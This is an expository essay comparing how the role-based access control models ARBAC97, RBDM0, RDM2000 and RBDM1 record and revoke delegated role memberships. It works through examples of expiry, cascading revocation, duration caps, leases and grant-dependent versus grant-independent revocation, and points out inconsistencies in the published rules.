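# Revoking delegated roles in RBDM0, RDM2000 and ARBAC97, and whether the rules fit agents that spawn agents

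## Roles, delegated memberships and the records each model keeps

In computer systems that use role-based access control (RBAC), administrators attach permissions to roles, such as physician or project lead, and people get those permissions by becoming members of the roles. Delegation lets a member pass a role membership to someone else, who can then do the work that goes with it. Revocation removes a membership, whether an administrator or another member gave it.

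*A Role-Based Delegation Model and Some Extensions* (Barka and Sandhu, 2000) gives the example of a university department chairperson who goes away and leaves the chairperson's permissions with one or more professors. When the chairperson returns, somebody has to take those permissions back, and by then other people may have them too. *Framework for Role-Based Delegation Models*, a companion paper by Barka and Sandhu from the same year, describes a chain in which Alice lends a role to Bob and Bob lends it to Charlie. Both men lose the role if Alice takes it back from Bob, if she leaves the role herself, or if Bob leaves the job that made him eligible to borrow it.

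A system can carry out these removals only if it recorded who delegated what to whom at the time of the delegation. Four models from 1997 to 2004 keep different records, so they can support different kinds of revocation.

### Users, roles and sessions in RBAC96

All four models build on RBAC96, a family of models that Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, put forward as a common reference. It has three basic sets. Users (U) are people, roles (R) are job functions or job titles, and permissions (P) are approvals to do something to some object, such as reading a file or debiting an account. Two relations connect the sets:

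- User assignment, UA ⊆ U × R, is a set of pairs. The pair (u, r) means that user u is a member of role r.
- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ P × R, is the matching set of pairs for permissions and roles.

Both relations are many-to-many: a user can have several roles and a role several members, and the same holds for permissions.

Roles usually form a hierarchy, which is a partial order written ≥. If x ≥ y, role x is senior to role y and inherits its permissions. If x inherits from y and y inherits from z, then x also inherits from z. Two different roles cannot inherit from each other.

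Sandhu and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital. Health-care provider is the most junior role, physician is senior to it, and primary-care physician and specialist physician are both senior to physician. Suppose the hospital lets every health-care provider read the appointment list and lets physicians write prescriptions. If Ana's only pair in UA is (Ana, physician), she can do both. Her membership of physician is explicit because it is recorded in UA, and her membership of health-care provider is implicit because it follows from the hierarchy. She gets none of the permissions that the hospital reserves for specialists, because a role inherits permissions only from roles junior to it.

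To use a role, a user opens a session and switches on some of the roles they hold, including junior ones. Ana can open a session with only the health-care provider role active, look up her appointments, and switch on the physician role when she needs to prescribe. The session has the permissions of all the roles active in it. It belongs to one user throughout, though a user may have several sessions open with different roles active in each. The purpose is least privilege, so that someone with a powerful role can leave it off until a task requires it.

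### What each model is for

*The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles* (Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer, 1999) describes how to divide the management of roles among many administrators. A large enterprise may have hundreds or thousands of roles and tens or hundreds of thousands of users, too many for a small security team to manage. In ARBAC97, each administrator belongs to an administrative role, separate from the regular roles, which determines which regular roles they can assign and to which users. The model's three parts cover assigning users to roles, assigning permissions to roles, and arranging the roles themselves. Only the part about users, URA97, matters here. Sandhu and his coauthors defined URA97 in 1997, completed the part about arranging roles in 1998, and published the whole model in February 1999.

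RBDM0 (role-based delegation model zero), which Barka and Sandhu presented in October 2000, lets members delegate their roles without involving a security officer. For example, a professor can delegate the professor role to a secretary to get some filing done. The model is deliberately small, with no role hierarchy and no partial delegation of a role. The delegate cannot pass the role on, a restriction known as one-step delegation. In the framework paper, Barka and Sandhu exclude multi-step delegation from the temporary delegations they model because it is "a very complicated issue". The delegator keeps the role during a temporary delegation. In a permanent delegation, which they treat separately, the delegator gives up the role for good, and only a security officer can remove the new member.

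RDM2000 (role-based delegation model 2000) adds role hierarchies and delegation in several steps, which RBDM0 left out. Zhang, Ahn and Chu published a first version in *A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation* in May 2001. Their fuller account, *A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation and Revocation*, followed in August 2003 and applied the model to a police department. Officers there work on several projects at once, around the clock, and a director may want a colleague and the colleague's staff to help on a project that is in trouble. RDM2000's additions are meant to support such arrangements without calling in a security officer each time, which would make real-time collaboration difficult or impossible. The hierarchy also lets members lend only part of their authority, since someone who may delegate a role may delegate a junior role instead.

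RBDM1 is Barka and Sandhu's own extension of RBDM0 to role hierarchies. It appears in Barka's 2002 doctoral dissertation, *Framework for Role-Based Delegation Models*, and in Barka and Sandhu's 2004 paper, *Role-Based Delegation Model/ Hierarchical Roles (RBDM1)*. It keeps RBDM0's one-step limit, so a project manager who was delegated rights over a budget by the department manager may not delegate them to a project member.

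| Model | Published | Who puts a user into a role | Role hierarchy | Steps of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBAC97 | 1999; parts date from 1997 and 1998 | An administrator | Yes | None |
| RBDM0 | 2000 | An original member of the role | No | One |
| RDM2000 | 2001; full version 2003 | An original member, or a delegate with leave to pass the role on | Yes | Several, up to a limit |
| RBDM1 | 2004 | An original member of the role or of a senior role | Yes | One |

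Assignment and delegation both add a member to a role. In their 2001 paper, Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two by the authority that the acting person uses. A security officer must first activate an administrative role to assign someone to a role, whereas a member who delegates activates only the regular role that he or she already has.

The models also differ on what counts as a user. The RBAC96 paper allows the concept to be extended to "intelligent autonomous agents" but limits users to human beings for simplicity, and RBDM0 and RDM2000 do the same. ARBAC97 defines a user as a human being or an autonomous agent, although all its examples are about employees.

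### The rules that authorize a new membership

Each model has a relation that fixes in advance which memberships people may grant. In ARBAC97 it is can_assign(x, c, Y), which means that a member of administrative role x, or of an administrative role senior to x, can assign a user who meets condition c to any regular role in the set Y. The condition is a Boolean expression about the roles the user already has or lacks.

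Sandhu and colleagues use an engineering department as their example. All its staff belong to the role ED. Project 1 has engineers (E1), production engineers (PE1), quality engineers (QE1) and a project lead (PL1), and a project security officer (PSO1) manages its role assignments. One rule is can_assign(PSO1, ED, {E1, PE1, QE1}). Alice is in PSO1 and Bob is in ED, so Alice can make Bob a production engineer. She cannot make him project lead, because PL1 is not in the set, and she cannot assign Charlie to any of the project's roles, because he is not in ED. A stricter rule could require a new production engineer to be in ED and not in QE1, which would stop Alice from giving one person both jobs. Sandhu and colleagues say explicitly that the condition is not an invariant. It must hold only at the time of assignment, so a later change in Bob's other roles does not by itself undo what Alice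 did.

RBDM0 needs to tell two kinds of member apart before it can state its rule. An original member is a user whom an administrator placed in the role. A delegated member is a user whom another member placed there. The model accordingly splits user assignment in two:

UA = UAO ∪ UAD, with UAO ∩ UAD = ∅

UAO contains the user-role pairs for original members, and UAD contains those for delegated members. The two sets don't overlap, so nobody can be both an original and a delegated member of the same role. Another function assigns a duration to every pair in UAD, so each delegation expires.

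The rule is a set of pairs of roles, can-delegate ⊆ R × R. If (a, b) is in it, an original member of role a can delegate a to an original member of role b. Suppose the set contains (professor, secretary), Alice (a different Alice from earlier) is an original member of professor, and Bob is an original member of secretary. Alice can then delegate professor to Bob, and the system adds (Bob, professor) to UAD. Secretary, the role that made Bob eligible, is his supporting role. If the set doesn't contain (professor, student), no professor can delegate the role to a student. At one point Barka's dissertation instead puts the delegate among the original members of a. That must be a slip, since it would let Bob delegate the role further, and a later example in the same chapter puts the delegate in UAD.

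RBDM1 keeps the two-place relation, but the role hierarchy makes it less obvious whether a rule covers only explicit members of a role or also implicit members, who belong to it through a more senior role. Barka and Sandhu consider the rule (PL1, E1) in a hierarchy with a director at the top, then project lead PL1, then PE1 and QE1 side by side, then E1. Alice, a project lead, can delegate PL1, or just PE1 or QE1, to Dan, an engineer in E1. Bob is a production engineer and only an implicit member of E1. If the rule covered only explicit members, Alice could delegate PL1 to Dan but not to Bob, who ranks above him. Barka and Sandhu call this an anomaly and choose the most liberal reading, which counts implicit members on both sides of the rule, so the director can also delegate PL1. Upward delegation remains impossible, because a senior member already has the junior role's permissions.

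RDM2000 takes the idea of a condition from ARBAC97 and adds a limit on the length of a delegation chain. Its rule can_delegate(r, c, n) lets a member of role r, or of a role senior to r, delegate r or a junior role to any user who meets condition c, provided that the chain is no longer than n. In the police example, can_delegate(PL1, PLO & PO2, 2) lets the lead of project 1 delegate that role, or a role junior to it, to anyone who is both a police officer (PLO) and a participant officer on project 2 (PO2), in a chain of at most two delegations.

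### RDM2000's delegation relation and its tree

The number n has a meaning only if the system can measure the length of a chain, which requires knowing how each delegated member came into the role. RDM2000 records this in the delegation relation, DLGT ⊆ UA × UA. Each entry ((u, r), (u′, r′)) links two memberships and means that user u, acting in role r, delegated role r′ to user u′. A delegation may also have constraints, such as a duration, but the relation omits them for simplicity.

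The police department supplies the example. John is the director (DIR). He makes Cathy lead of project 1 (PL1) and makes David a collaborator on project 2 (PC2). Cathy then makes Mark and Lewis collaborators on project 1 (PC1). DLGT has four entries:

- D1: ((John, DIR), (Cathy, PL1))
- D2: ((Cathy, PL1), (Mark, PC1))
- D3: ((Cathy, PL1), (Lewis, PC1))
- D4: ((John, DIR), (David, PC2))

Together they form a tree:

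```
(John, DIR)                 depth 0, original membership
├── (Cathy, PL1)            depth 1
│   ├── (Mark, PC1)         depth 2
│   └── (Lewis, PC1)        depth 2
└── (David, PC2)            depth 1
```

Every node is a membership rather than a person, so Cathy's other roles don't appear in this tree, and every edge is a delegation. Zhang and colleagues define three functions on the tree. Prior maps a membership to the one it was delegated from, so Prior(Mark, PC1) = (Cathy, PL1), and it returns nothing for an original membership. Path applies Prior repeatedly until it reaches an original membership. Mark's delegation path is (Mark, PC1), (Cathy, PL1), (John, DIR). Depth counts the steps on that path, two in Mark's case. A delegation tree consists of all the paths that lead back to the same original membership. They also distinguish delegations by original members, here D1 and D4, from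 delegations by delegated members, here D2 and D3.

Cathy's delegation to Mark shows how the rule and the record work together. Under can_delegate(PL1, PLO & PO2, 2), the system checks that:

1. Cathy has PL1 active in a session.
2. Her own delegation came with leave to delegate further. John chose this when he delegated to her.
3. PL1 is the role in the rule, or senior to it.
4. Mark meets the condition. He is a participant officer on project 2, and all officers belong to PLO.
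5. PC1 is junior to PL1.
6. Cathy's depth is below the limit. It is 1, and the limit is 2.

Mark, at depth 2, would fail the last check if he tried to pass PC1 on under a rule with the same limit. The limit doesn't restrict how many people one member can delegate to, so Cathy could delegate PC1 to forty officers, all at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues therefore pair the limit, which the organization sets as policy, with the yes-or-no choice in check 2, which each delegator makes for each delegation. John could have lent Cathy the role without letting her pass it on, and the tree would have ended with her.

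### How the record limits the revocation

ARBAC97 stores the least of the three models. Its user-assignment relation (UA) pairs Bob with his role but doesn't record which administrator put him there. If Alice and Charlie both assign Bob to the same role, UA still has one pair. Sandhu and colleagues defend this on the grounds that administrators assign people to roles because the organization needs them there, "not at the grantor's whim". When Bob moves to another project, it doesn't matter which administrator removes him, and when Alice changes jobs, there is no reason for Bob to lose a role he still needs. The argument works well for assignments by administrators, but it is much weaker for a role that a colleague lent as a favour for a week, because that membership depends entirely on the delegator's own wishes and standing.

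RBDM0 also records whether each member of a role is original or delegated. This is enough to apply its basic revocation rule, under which any original member of a role may remove any delegated member. The system looks for the person revoking in UAO, which lists original members, and for the delegate in UAD, which lists delegated members. It can't enforce a rule that only the delegator may revoke, because it doesn't record who delegated the role. If Bob and Charlie are both professors and one of them has delegated the role to Sandy, a secretary, UAD contains the same pair, (Sandy, professor), whichever of them did it.

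The police tree shows the loss more clearly. In this format, UAD would contain (Cathy, PL1), (Mark, PC1), (Lewis, PC1) and (David, PC2), in no particular order and without the tree's edges. The list would not show that Mark's membership came through Cathy, or that David's did not, so it would be impossible to determine from it whom to remove if someone asked to remove everyone Cathy brought in.

Barka and Sandhu knew this and present the basic rule as a simplification. One drawback they list of letting only the delegator revoke is the need to keep track of who the delegator is, which they expect to be "especially cumbersome" with many users. Their sketch of a two-step version adds a third set, UADD, for members at the second step. In the police example, UADD would contain Mark and Lewis, so the system would record their depth but still not whose delegates they were.

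In their 2003 paper, Zhang and colleagues object that RBDM0 does not formalize how UAO and UAD relate. They argue that without a delegation relation, neither delegator-only revocation nor two-step delegation can be formalized. They are right about these extensions, but the objection matters less for the basic model, because its only revocation rule does not need a delegation relation.

Given DLGT, delegator-only revocation requires that the membership in which a person acts equal Prior of the membership he or she wants to remove. Cathy can therefore revoke Mark's membership and John cannot, although a broader rule could allow John to do so because he is on Mark's path. Following DLGT downward from Cathy's membership gives the memberships that depend on it.

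The tree's drawback is that every delegated membership has exactly one delegator. This is because Zhang and colleagues assume in 2001 that each user-role pair is unique, so that the pair identifies one delegation, and both of their papers forbid delegating a role to somebody who is already a member of it. If John also wanted to vouch for Mark as a collaborator on project 1, the model could not record it.

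RBDM1 allows two users to delegate the same role to the same person. In the 2004 paper, Alice and Dave, both project leads, each delegate PL1 to Bob, and when Alice revokes her delegation, Bob stays in the role through Dave. The model also lets only the delegator revoke. Yet its formal definition consists of RBDM0's components plus the role hierarchy, and no component identifies the delegator. Both delegations to Bob would be stored as a single pair (Bob, PL1) in UAD, and the system could not determine whether Alice's revocation should remove it. Anyone who builds RBDM1 has to add a record with one entry per delegation rather than per membership.

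The records of all three delegation models omit the supporting role, which is the role that made a user eligible to receive a delegated one. RBDM1 requires that Bob lose the borrowed role when he loses his supporting role, but UAD does not contain the supporting role. In DLGT, the entry for Cathy and Mark includes the role in which Cathy acted and the role Mark received, but not the membership of PO2 that qualified him. The system can work out Mark's supporting role from the rules only if he has just one role that could have qualified him.

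The police prototype of RDM2000 stores the delegation tree as a database table and keeps a separate log of every delegation and revocation for security officers to review. Even in a system built on RBDM0, a log like that would preserve the delegator's name, so an investigator could find it later. The revocation rules, however, use the relations, not the log. Every delegated membership in the police tree descends from John's original membership, which an administrator gave him and an administrator can take away. Even RDM2000's relations don't settle what should then happen to the memberships below his. Zhang and colleagues raise the question but leave it for future work.

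## Setting an expiry when the role is delegated

Revocation is easiest to arrange when the role is delegated, because if the delegator sets an expiry then, nobody has to remember to take the role back later. RBDM0 requires an expiry for every delegation, and RDM2000 makes it optional. RDM2000 also lets a delegate pass the role on, in which case an expiry can limit much less than the delegator intended.

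### The duration function in RBDM0

In RBDM0, the delegator chooses how long each delegated membership lasts. A duration function maps each membership in UAD to a single duration from a set, T. When the time runs out, the membership ends automatically, although an original member of the role can end it sooner.

Barka's dissertation treats a duration as an interval with a start and an end. In its example, Alice delegates role a to Bob with T = <10.2, 1300, 24>, which means for 24 hours from 13:00 on 2 October. Bob loses the role at 13:00 on 3 October, even if neither Alice nor a security officer is there to revoke it.

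Barka and Sandhu see two advantages in this. A timeout triggers itself, so no one has to remember to remove Bob from the role. The system also doesn't need to track who delegated the role, because it only has to check the expiry on Bob's membership. That suits RBDM0, which keeps no record of the delegator.

They acknowledge that a delegate who misuses the role can do great harm before the time is up, so timeouts alone don't make a system secure. The delegator also has to guess in advance how long the work will take, and may choose the wrong duration. According to Barka and Sandhu's RBDM1 paper, too long a duration increases risk because the delegate can keep using the permissions, while too short a duration may stop the delegate from finishing the task.

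RBDM0 doesn't limit that guess. Its can-delegate relation contains pairs of roles but no times, so a professor who may delegate the role to a secretary for an afternoon may also delegate it for ten years. An organization could leave long durations out of T, but Barka and Sandhu don't propose this.

RBDM1's single record for Bob's two delegations of PL1, from Alice and from Dave, also causes a problem with expiry, because the duration function it inherits returns only one duration for the pair (Bob, PL1). Suppose Alice's delegation runs until Friday and Dave's until the following Wednesday. If the system keeps Alice's date, Bob loses the role five days early. If it keeps Dave's date and Dave then revokes his delegation, Bob keeps the role until Wednesday, even though Alice's delegation should have ended on Friday. RBDM1 needs a separate entry for each delegation anyway, and that entry should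 also hold the expiry.

### Expiry as a scheduled revocation in RDM2000

In the 2001 version of RDM2000, Zhang and colleagues recommended timeouts for short delegations but left the formal treatment for later. The 2003 version supplies it as Rule 10:

der_can_revoke_auto_expire(u, r, rvk_opt) ← expires(duration(u, r))

The rule's condition is on the right and its result is on the left. If user u's membership in role r has expired, the system may revoke it by the method named in rvk_opt. Zhang and colleagues call this a "scheduled user revocation". The delegator decides on the revocation and its method in advance, and the system carries it out when the membership expires.

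The method determines which roles and which people a revocation in RDM2000 affects. A weak revocation removes the delegate only from the delegated role, while a strong one also removes the delegate from roles senior to it. A cascading revocation also removes anyone the delegate passed the role to, while a noncascading one leaves them in place. A delegator who sets a duration has to make these choices at the start, before knowing whether the delegate will pass the role on.

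In RDM2000, a delegation without a duration is permanent unless another user revokes it. "Permanent" has a weaker meaning here than in Barka and Sandhu's framework, because the delegator can still revoke the delegation later.

Some delegations have good reason to be open-ended. Zhang, Oh and Sandhu (2003), whose *PBDM* is a separate model from another group, say that moving job functions down to lower positions in an organization needs durable delegation, while covering for an absent colleague or collaborating on a piece of work needs temporary delegation. But an open-ended delegation lasts until somebody remembers to revoke it, which is the problem timeouts are meant to solve.

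### Deloris lends Daniel a role for 30 days

The police prototype of RDM2000 logged a request on 24 December 2001 that shows how these choices work together. Deloris Alston, who leads a project called "test", has a reserve officer, Daniel Cunius, on her team for 30 days. Acting in the project lead role (PL1), she delegates the junior role of participant officer (PO1) to him. Her request has three settings:

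- The option to delegate further is TRUE.
- The duration is 30 days.
- The revocation method is WNDR, which stands for weak, noncascading and grant-dependent.

Grant-dependent means that only the delegator may revoke. This has little bearing on the expiry itself, which no person has to request.

The rule engine runs the same checks as for Cathy's delegation to Mark, here under a rule that covers reserve officers and sets a depth limit of 2. It also checks for conflicts between roles and between users, finds none, and authorizes the request. The logged program doesn't examine the duration or the revocation method, so the engine would have authorized the request even if Deloris had asked for 3,000 days.

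Daniel's membership ends on 23 January 2002. To pass the role on before then, he needs both Deloris's permission and a delegation rule for PO1 or a role junior to it. The rule's depth limit must be at least 2 because he is already at depth 1. The two rules printed in the log don't cover him because both are for PL1, which is senior to his role.

Suppose the department adds the rule can_delegate(PO1, PLO, 2), which lets participant officers delegate PO1 to any police officer. On 20 January, Daniel delegates PO1 to an officer named Maya for 30 days. Three days later, his own membership expires. Because Deloris chose a noncascading expiry, Maya keeps the role until 19 February, 27 days after Daniel loses it. If Daniel had set no duration, she would keep it until someone revoked it.

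Deloris could have prevented this by choosing a cascading expiry, which would have removed Maya along with Daniel on 23 January, or by not allowing Daniel to delegate. Neither the 30-day limit nor any other rule in RDM2000 stops a delegate from granting a membership that outlasts their own.

### How short durations add up

The effect grows with the length of the chain. Suppose each delegation lasts 60 minutes, and each delegate passes the role on one minute before losing it. Deloris delegates to Daniel at minute 0, Daniel to Maya at minute 59, and Maya to a third officer, Omar, at minute 118. All the expiries are noncascading. The table compares this with a rule that no delegation may outlast the one it came from.

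| Delegate | Delegation made at | Expiry with a fresh 60 minutes | Expiry if no delegation may outlast its parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | minute 0 | minute 60 | minute 60 |
| Maya | minute 59 | minute 119 | minute 60 |
| Omar | minute 118 | minute 178 | none, because Maya has already lost the role |

If each delegation gets a fresh duration, a role that Deloris lent for an hour stays in use for almost three hours. A chain of n delegations of L minutes, each made one minute before the previous one ends, keeps the role in use for nL − (n − 1) minutes. For 24 one-hour delegations, that is 1,417 minutes, or nearly a day.

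RDM2000's depth limit may not prevent this. Under a limit of 2, Maya is at depth 2 and cannot delegate while Daniel is still above her. But Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a noncascading revocation removes someone from the middle of a chain, the person revoking should take over as delegator. At minute 60, then, Deloris replaces Daniel as Maya's delegator, and Maya moves up to depth 1. If Daniel gave her permission to delegate, she can now pass the role to Omar, and the same can happen at every later expiry.

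She could also pass the role back to Daniel. RDM2000 forbids delegating a role to a current member, but Daniel is no longer a member by minute 118. This way, two officers could pass a 60-minute role back and forth indefinitely without exceeding the depth limit. To prevent this, the system would have to count depth from the original chain or stop the duration from restarting with each delegation.

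### Capping a delegation at its parent's expiry

The rule in the table's last column can be written as follows:

expiry of the new delegation = the earlier of the requested expiry and the delegator's own expiry

If Daniel's membership ends at minute 60, Maya's membership and that of anyone she delegates to end by then. This cap is an addition to the models. RBDM0 and RBDM1 don't need it, because only original members can delegate and their memberships have no duration. The two-step version that Barka and Sandhu sketch has no rule for durations at the second step. RDM2000 allows temporary chains but has no such rule either.

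*Flexible and Manageable Delegation of Authority in RBAC*, by Nguyen, Su and colleagues, describes a different role-based model that contains something close to it. Every delegation has two periods that start together. The first, T, is how long the delegate holds the role. (It is a single period, unlike RBDM0's set T.) The second, DT, limits further delegation. If the delegate makes a delegation, both of its periods must fit inside DT.

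Setting DT equal to T produces the strict cap, so every membership in the example ends by minute 60. If Deloris instead gives Daniel a T of 60 minutes and a DT of 180, the whole sequence up to minute 178 is allowed, but no membership can continue beyond minute 180. Deloris thus limits both how long Daniel may hold the role and how long it may circulate.

Nguyen and colleagues separate the two periods because a delegate should sometimes outlast the delegator. In their example, a US president with a four-year term appoints the head of the Federal Reserve for ten years. A Federal Reserve chair actually serves four years, but many appointments do outlast the term of the person who made them, and a strict cap would prevent them. The cap makes more sense when a delegate is only helping with the delegator's task.

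When a request exceeds the allowed period, the system can refuse it or grant a shorter period. Nguyen and colleagues describe both approaches and favour shortening where people's roles change often, since a delegator may not know exactly what they are entitled to give. The drawback is that if Daniel asks for an hour on Maya's behalf at minute 59, she gets one minute. Unless the system tells them, Maya may start work she has no time to finish.

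A cap is easier to implement than a cascading expiry because the system needs to look up Daniel's expiry only once, when he delegates to Maya, and can then store her shortened expiry without keeping a link between them. With a cascading expiry, the system has to find everyone below Daniel when his time runs out, or check their delegation paths whenever they activate the role. But if Deloris revokes Daniel's membership early, at minute 10, a cap leaves Maya's stored expiry unchanged, and the system still needs the delegation tree to find her.

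### Fixed lifetimes and renewable leases

Even with a cap, the delegator still has to guess how long the work will take. If the project needs Daniel for only 12 days, he keeps the role for another 18. If it needs him for 35, he loses the role with five days of work left. A longer duration increases the exposure (the time during which a delegate could misuse a role they no longer need), while a shorter one makes an interruption more likely.

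A lease is a short membership that ends unless somebody renews it. It avoids much of the guessing because the total length can follow the work. If a delegate on an eight-hour job starts misusing the role after ten minutes, a fixed eight-hour delegation leaves the role in place for another 470 minutes unless somebody steps in. A five-minute lease would end within five minutes of the last renewal.

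The job now needs 95 renewals after the initial grant, and it stops if a renewal fails for too long. Renewing halfway through each lease roughly doubles that number but leaves two and a half minutes to recover from a fault. A 60-minute lease renewed at the halfway point leaves half an hour, but allows up to an hour's exposure after the delegator decides to stop. The delegator still has to balance exposure against interruption, but the choice now depends on how long the renewal service might be down, which is easier to estimate than the length of an unfamiliar task.

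None of the three delegation models defines a way to renew a delegation. RDM2000 bans delegating a role to a current member, so Deloris cannot extend Daniel's 30 days by delegating PO1 to him again on day 29. She has to revoke his membership first or let it expire, and he is without the role until she delegates it again. A system with leases would need a separate operation to change the expiry of an existing delegation.

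A lease would also need a rule about who can renew it. If the delegate can renew without anyone's approval, a delegate who is misusing the role can keep renewing it, and the lease protects only against one who has crashed or lost the connection. To limit misuse, the system has to check before each renewal that the delegator still wants the delegation and still holds the role. A department chairperson on leave cannot approve a renewal every five minutes, so a server would have to renew on a standing instruction that the chairperson can cancel. Heartbeat credentials for AI agents also depend on repeated renewal. For a colleague covering a week's absence, a fixed duration is simpler and probably good enough.

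Leases in a chain need the cap too. Suppose Daniel, Maya and Omar each have a five-minute lease, renewed by the person above them. Deloris renews Daniel's for the last time at minute 0. Without the cap, Daniel can renew Maya's just before minute 5, and Maya can renew Omar's just before minute 10, so Omar keeps the role until almost minute 15. With the cap, all three leases end by minute 5. Renewals have to start at the top of the chain, since Maya cannot get a full five minutes while Daniel has only one left.

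Five minutes is still long enough to copy a case file or alter a record. A delegator who sees that happening needs a way to end the membership at once, and if the delegator is away, somebody else may need the authority to do it.

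## Deciding who may revoke

If only the delegator can end a delegation, a delegate who misuses the role can keep it while the delegator is unreachable. ARBAC97 avoids this by leaving revocation to administrators, and RBDM0 by allowing every original member of the role to revoke. RBDM1 allows only the delegator to revoke, so the risk remains. RDM2000 has a narrow rule and a wide one for who may revoke, and an organization can choose between them for each role.

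### Administrators with the role in their range

In ARBAC97, can_revoke(x, Y) means that a member of administrative role x, or of an administrative role senior to x, can remove any user from any regular role in the set Y. Sandhu and colleagues write Y as a range in the role hierarchy. A square bracket includes the role beside it and a round bracket leaves it out, so [E1, PL1) covers E1 and the roles between it and PL1, but not PL1 itself. Their engineering department has four rules:

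| Administrative role | Range | Roles covered |
|---|---|---|
| Project 1 security officer (PSO1) | [E1, PL1) | E1, PE1, QE1 |
| Project 2 security officer (PSO2) | [E2, PL2) | E2, PE2, QE2 |
| Department security officer (DSO) | (ED, DIR) | All roles in both projects, including PL1 and PL2 |
| Senior security officer (SSO) | [ED, DIR] | The same roles, plus ED and DIR |

Any member of PSO1, DSO or SSO can therefore remove Bob from production engineering. Only a member of DSO or SSO can remove a project lead.

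The relation does not refer to the administrator who made the assignment, so if Alice leaves PSO1 and Dorothy replaces her, Dorothy can revoke everything Alice assigned. This follows from the view of Sandhu and colleagues that assignments serve the organization, which they also use as an argument against cascading revocation.

Sandhu and colleagues considered adding conditions to can_revoke, as can_assign has, but decided against it because they saw no clear enough use for them. Their example is an employee, Bob, who is moving from sales to engineering and belongs to both departments for a while. A conditional rule could let the engineering officer remove Bob from sales as long as he is in engineering, in case he spends too much time on his old job. If the sales officer had the matching power over engineering roles, each could remove Bob from the other's department. Whoever acted first would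 block the other, because the removal would cancel the condition that the other officer relied on.

### Any original member, or only the delegator

In RBDM0, any original member of a role can revoke a delegated membership in it. Barka and Sandhu see no need for a can-revoke relation, because the person revoking and the membership being revoked belong to the same role. They chose this rule for simplicity, but it also lets original members protect the role by removing a delegate who behaves badly without waiting for the timeout. However, the rule can cause conflict, for example when one professor removes a delegate whom another professor still needs.

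Barka and Sandhu's framework paper names the two policies. Grant-dependent revocation lets only the delegator remove the delegate. Grant-independent revocation lets any member of the delegator's role do so, although the paper's example narrows this to original members. The text treats both policies as useful for temporary delegation. A diagram in the same paper assigns grant-dependent revocation to cases where members delegate for themselves, and grant-independent revocation to cases where an agent delegates on a member's behalf. The text gives no reason for this division, but it makes some sense, because a member who was too busy or too far away to delegate in person may also be unavailable to revoke.

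The extension of RBDM0 adopts the grant-dependent policy. Barka and Sandhu expect it to make revocation easier to control and to end conflict among original members. They say its disadvantages are that the system must record the delegator and needs policies for delegates whose delegator loses the role and for delegates with more than one delegator. Misconduct can also continue for a long time before anyone with the power to stop it acts.

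This is the standard policy in RBDM1. Barka and Sandhu take it from classical discretionary access control, in which the owner of a file decides who else may use it. Alice, a project lead, acts as an owner of PL1 because she is an original member of the role, so she decides whether to lend it and when to take it back. Sandhu had rejected this reasoning for administrators' assignments five years earlier, in ARBAC97. A member's loan is more personal than an administrator's assignment, but once the delegate harms the organization, the organization has its own reason to end the loan.

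RBDM1 does have a relation for revocation, Can-Revoke ⊆ R × R. A pair (x, y) means that a member of role x who delegated x to a member of role y can revoke that delegation. But a pair of roles cannot identify a person, so only the explanation of the relation restricts revocation to the delegator.

### The two relations in RDM2000

RDM2000 has a separate relation for each policy, can_revokeGD for grant-dependent revocation and can_revokeGI for grant-independent revocation. Each relation is a set of roles. Grant-dependent revocation is the default, so anyone who can delegate a role can also take it back.

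Zhang and colleagues apply both relations to the police tree in their 2003 paper. John, the director, had delegated PL1 to Cathy and PC2 to David, and Cathy had delegated PC1 to Mark and Lewis. Their two tables, combined here, show who can remove whom when each relation contains the roles DIR and PL1:

| Relation | Revoking role | Roles that can be revoked | Who can revoke | Who can lose a role |
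|---|---|---|---|---|
| can_revokeGD | DIR | DIR, PL1, PC2 | John | Cathy, David |
| can_revokeGD | PL1 | PC1 | Cathy | Mark, Lewis |
| can_revokeGI | DIR | DIR, PL1, PC1, PC2 | John | Cathy, Mark, Lewis, David |
| can_revokeGI | PL1 | PL1, PC1 | John, Cathy | Mark, Lewis |

Under the grant-dependent relation, John can remove Cathy and David but not Mark, because Cathy delegated the role to Mark. Under the grant-independent relation, John can remove all four.

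John can get around the grant-dependent limit. He can remove Cathy without cascading and, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, take over as delegator of the people below her. Mark is then John's own delegate, so John can remove him too, but Cathy loses PL1 until John delegates it to her again.

### Two meanings of grant-independent

The 2003 paper defines grant-independent revocation inconsistently. Its general discussion lets any original user of the delegating role revoke, but its formal definition lets anyone earlier in the delegation path do so. The table above follows the formal definition.

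The difference matters for Mark because Cathy delegated to him using the role PL1, which makes PL1 the delegating role. An administrator in the same police department has made Deloris a project lead, so she is an original member of PL1. John also counts as an original member through his senior role. Cathy is not an original member because she received PL1 by delegation.

| Who has the power to revoke | Who can remove Mark from PC1 |
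|---|---|
| The delegator only | Cathy |
| Anyone earlier in the delegation path | Cathy and John |
| Any original member of the delegating role | John, Deloris and any other original lead of project 1 |

Only John qualifies under both versions of grant-independent revocation. The formal definition excludes Deloris, so a department could not rely on her to cover for Cathy.

The confusion probably arose because the definitions changed between the 2001 and 2003 versions. In 2001, Zhang and colleagues used "grant-dependent" for revocation by anyone earlier in the delegation path and "grant-independent" for revocation by any original user of the role being revoked. In their engineering example, the director, Lejk, delegates the project lead role to Linda, who delegates production engineering to Alice. Under the grant-dependent table, Linda and Lejk can remove Alice. Under the grant-independent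 table, the original project lead, two original production engineers and Lejk can remove her, but Linda cannot. By 2003, grant-dependent revocation had narrowed to the delegator alone. The wording about the path had moved to grant-independent revocation, which also kept the wording about original users.

The same mixture seems to have damaged the rule that authorizes a grant-independent revocation. Rule 7 of the 2003 paper lets user u, acting in role r, remove user u′ from role r′ if three conditions hold:

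1. User u has role r active in a session.
2. The relation can_revokeGI contains r′.
3. A membership (u″, r″) is on the delegation path of (u′, r′).

Condition 3 should check that the person revoking is on the delegate's path, but it checks for a third person, u″, who appears nowhere else in the rule. Every delegated membership has somebody on its path, so the test always succeeds. The matching rule from 2001, then called grant-dependent, correctly applies the same test to the revoker and the revoker's role.

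Condition 2 is faulty as well. The tables list the role in which a person revokes, but the rule looks up r′, the role to be removed. This lookup also dates from 2001, when the relations did list the roles to be removed. If DIR and PL1 are the only entries, as in the tables, Rule 7 lets any officer with any active role, including Mark, David or somebody from an unrelated project, remove Cathy from PL1. But nobody can remove Mark from PC1, because that role isn't listed.

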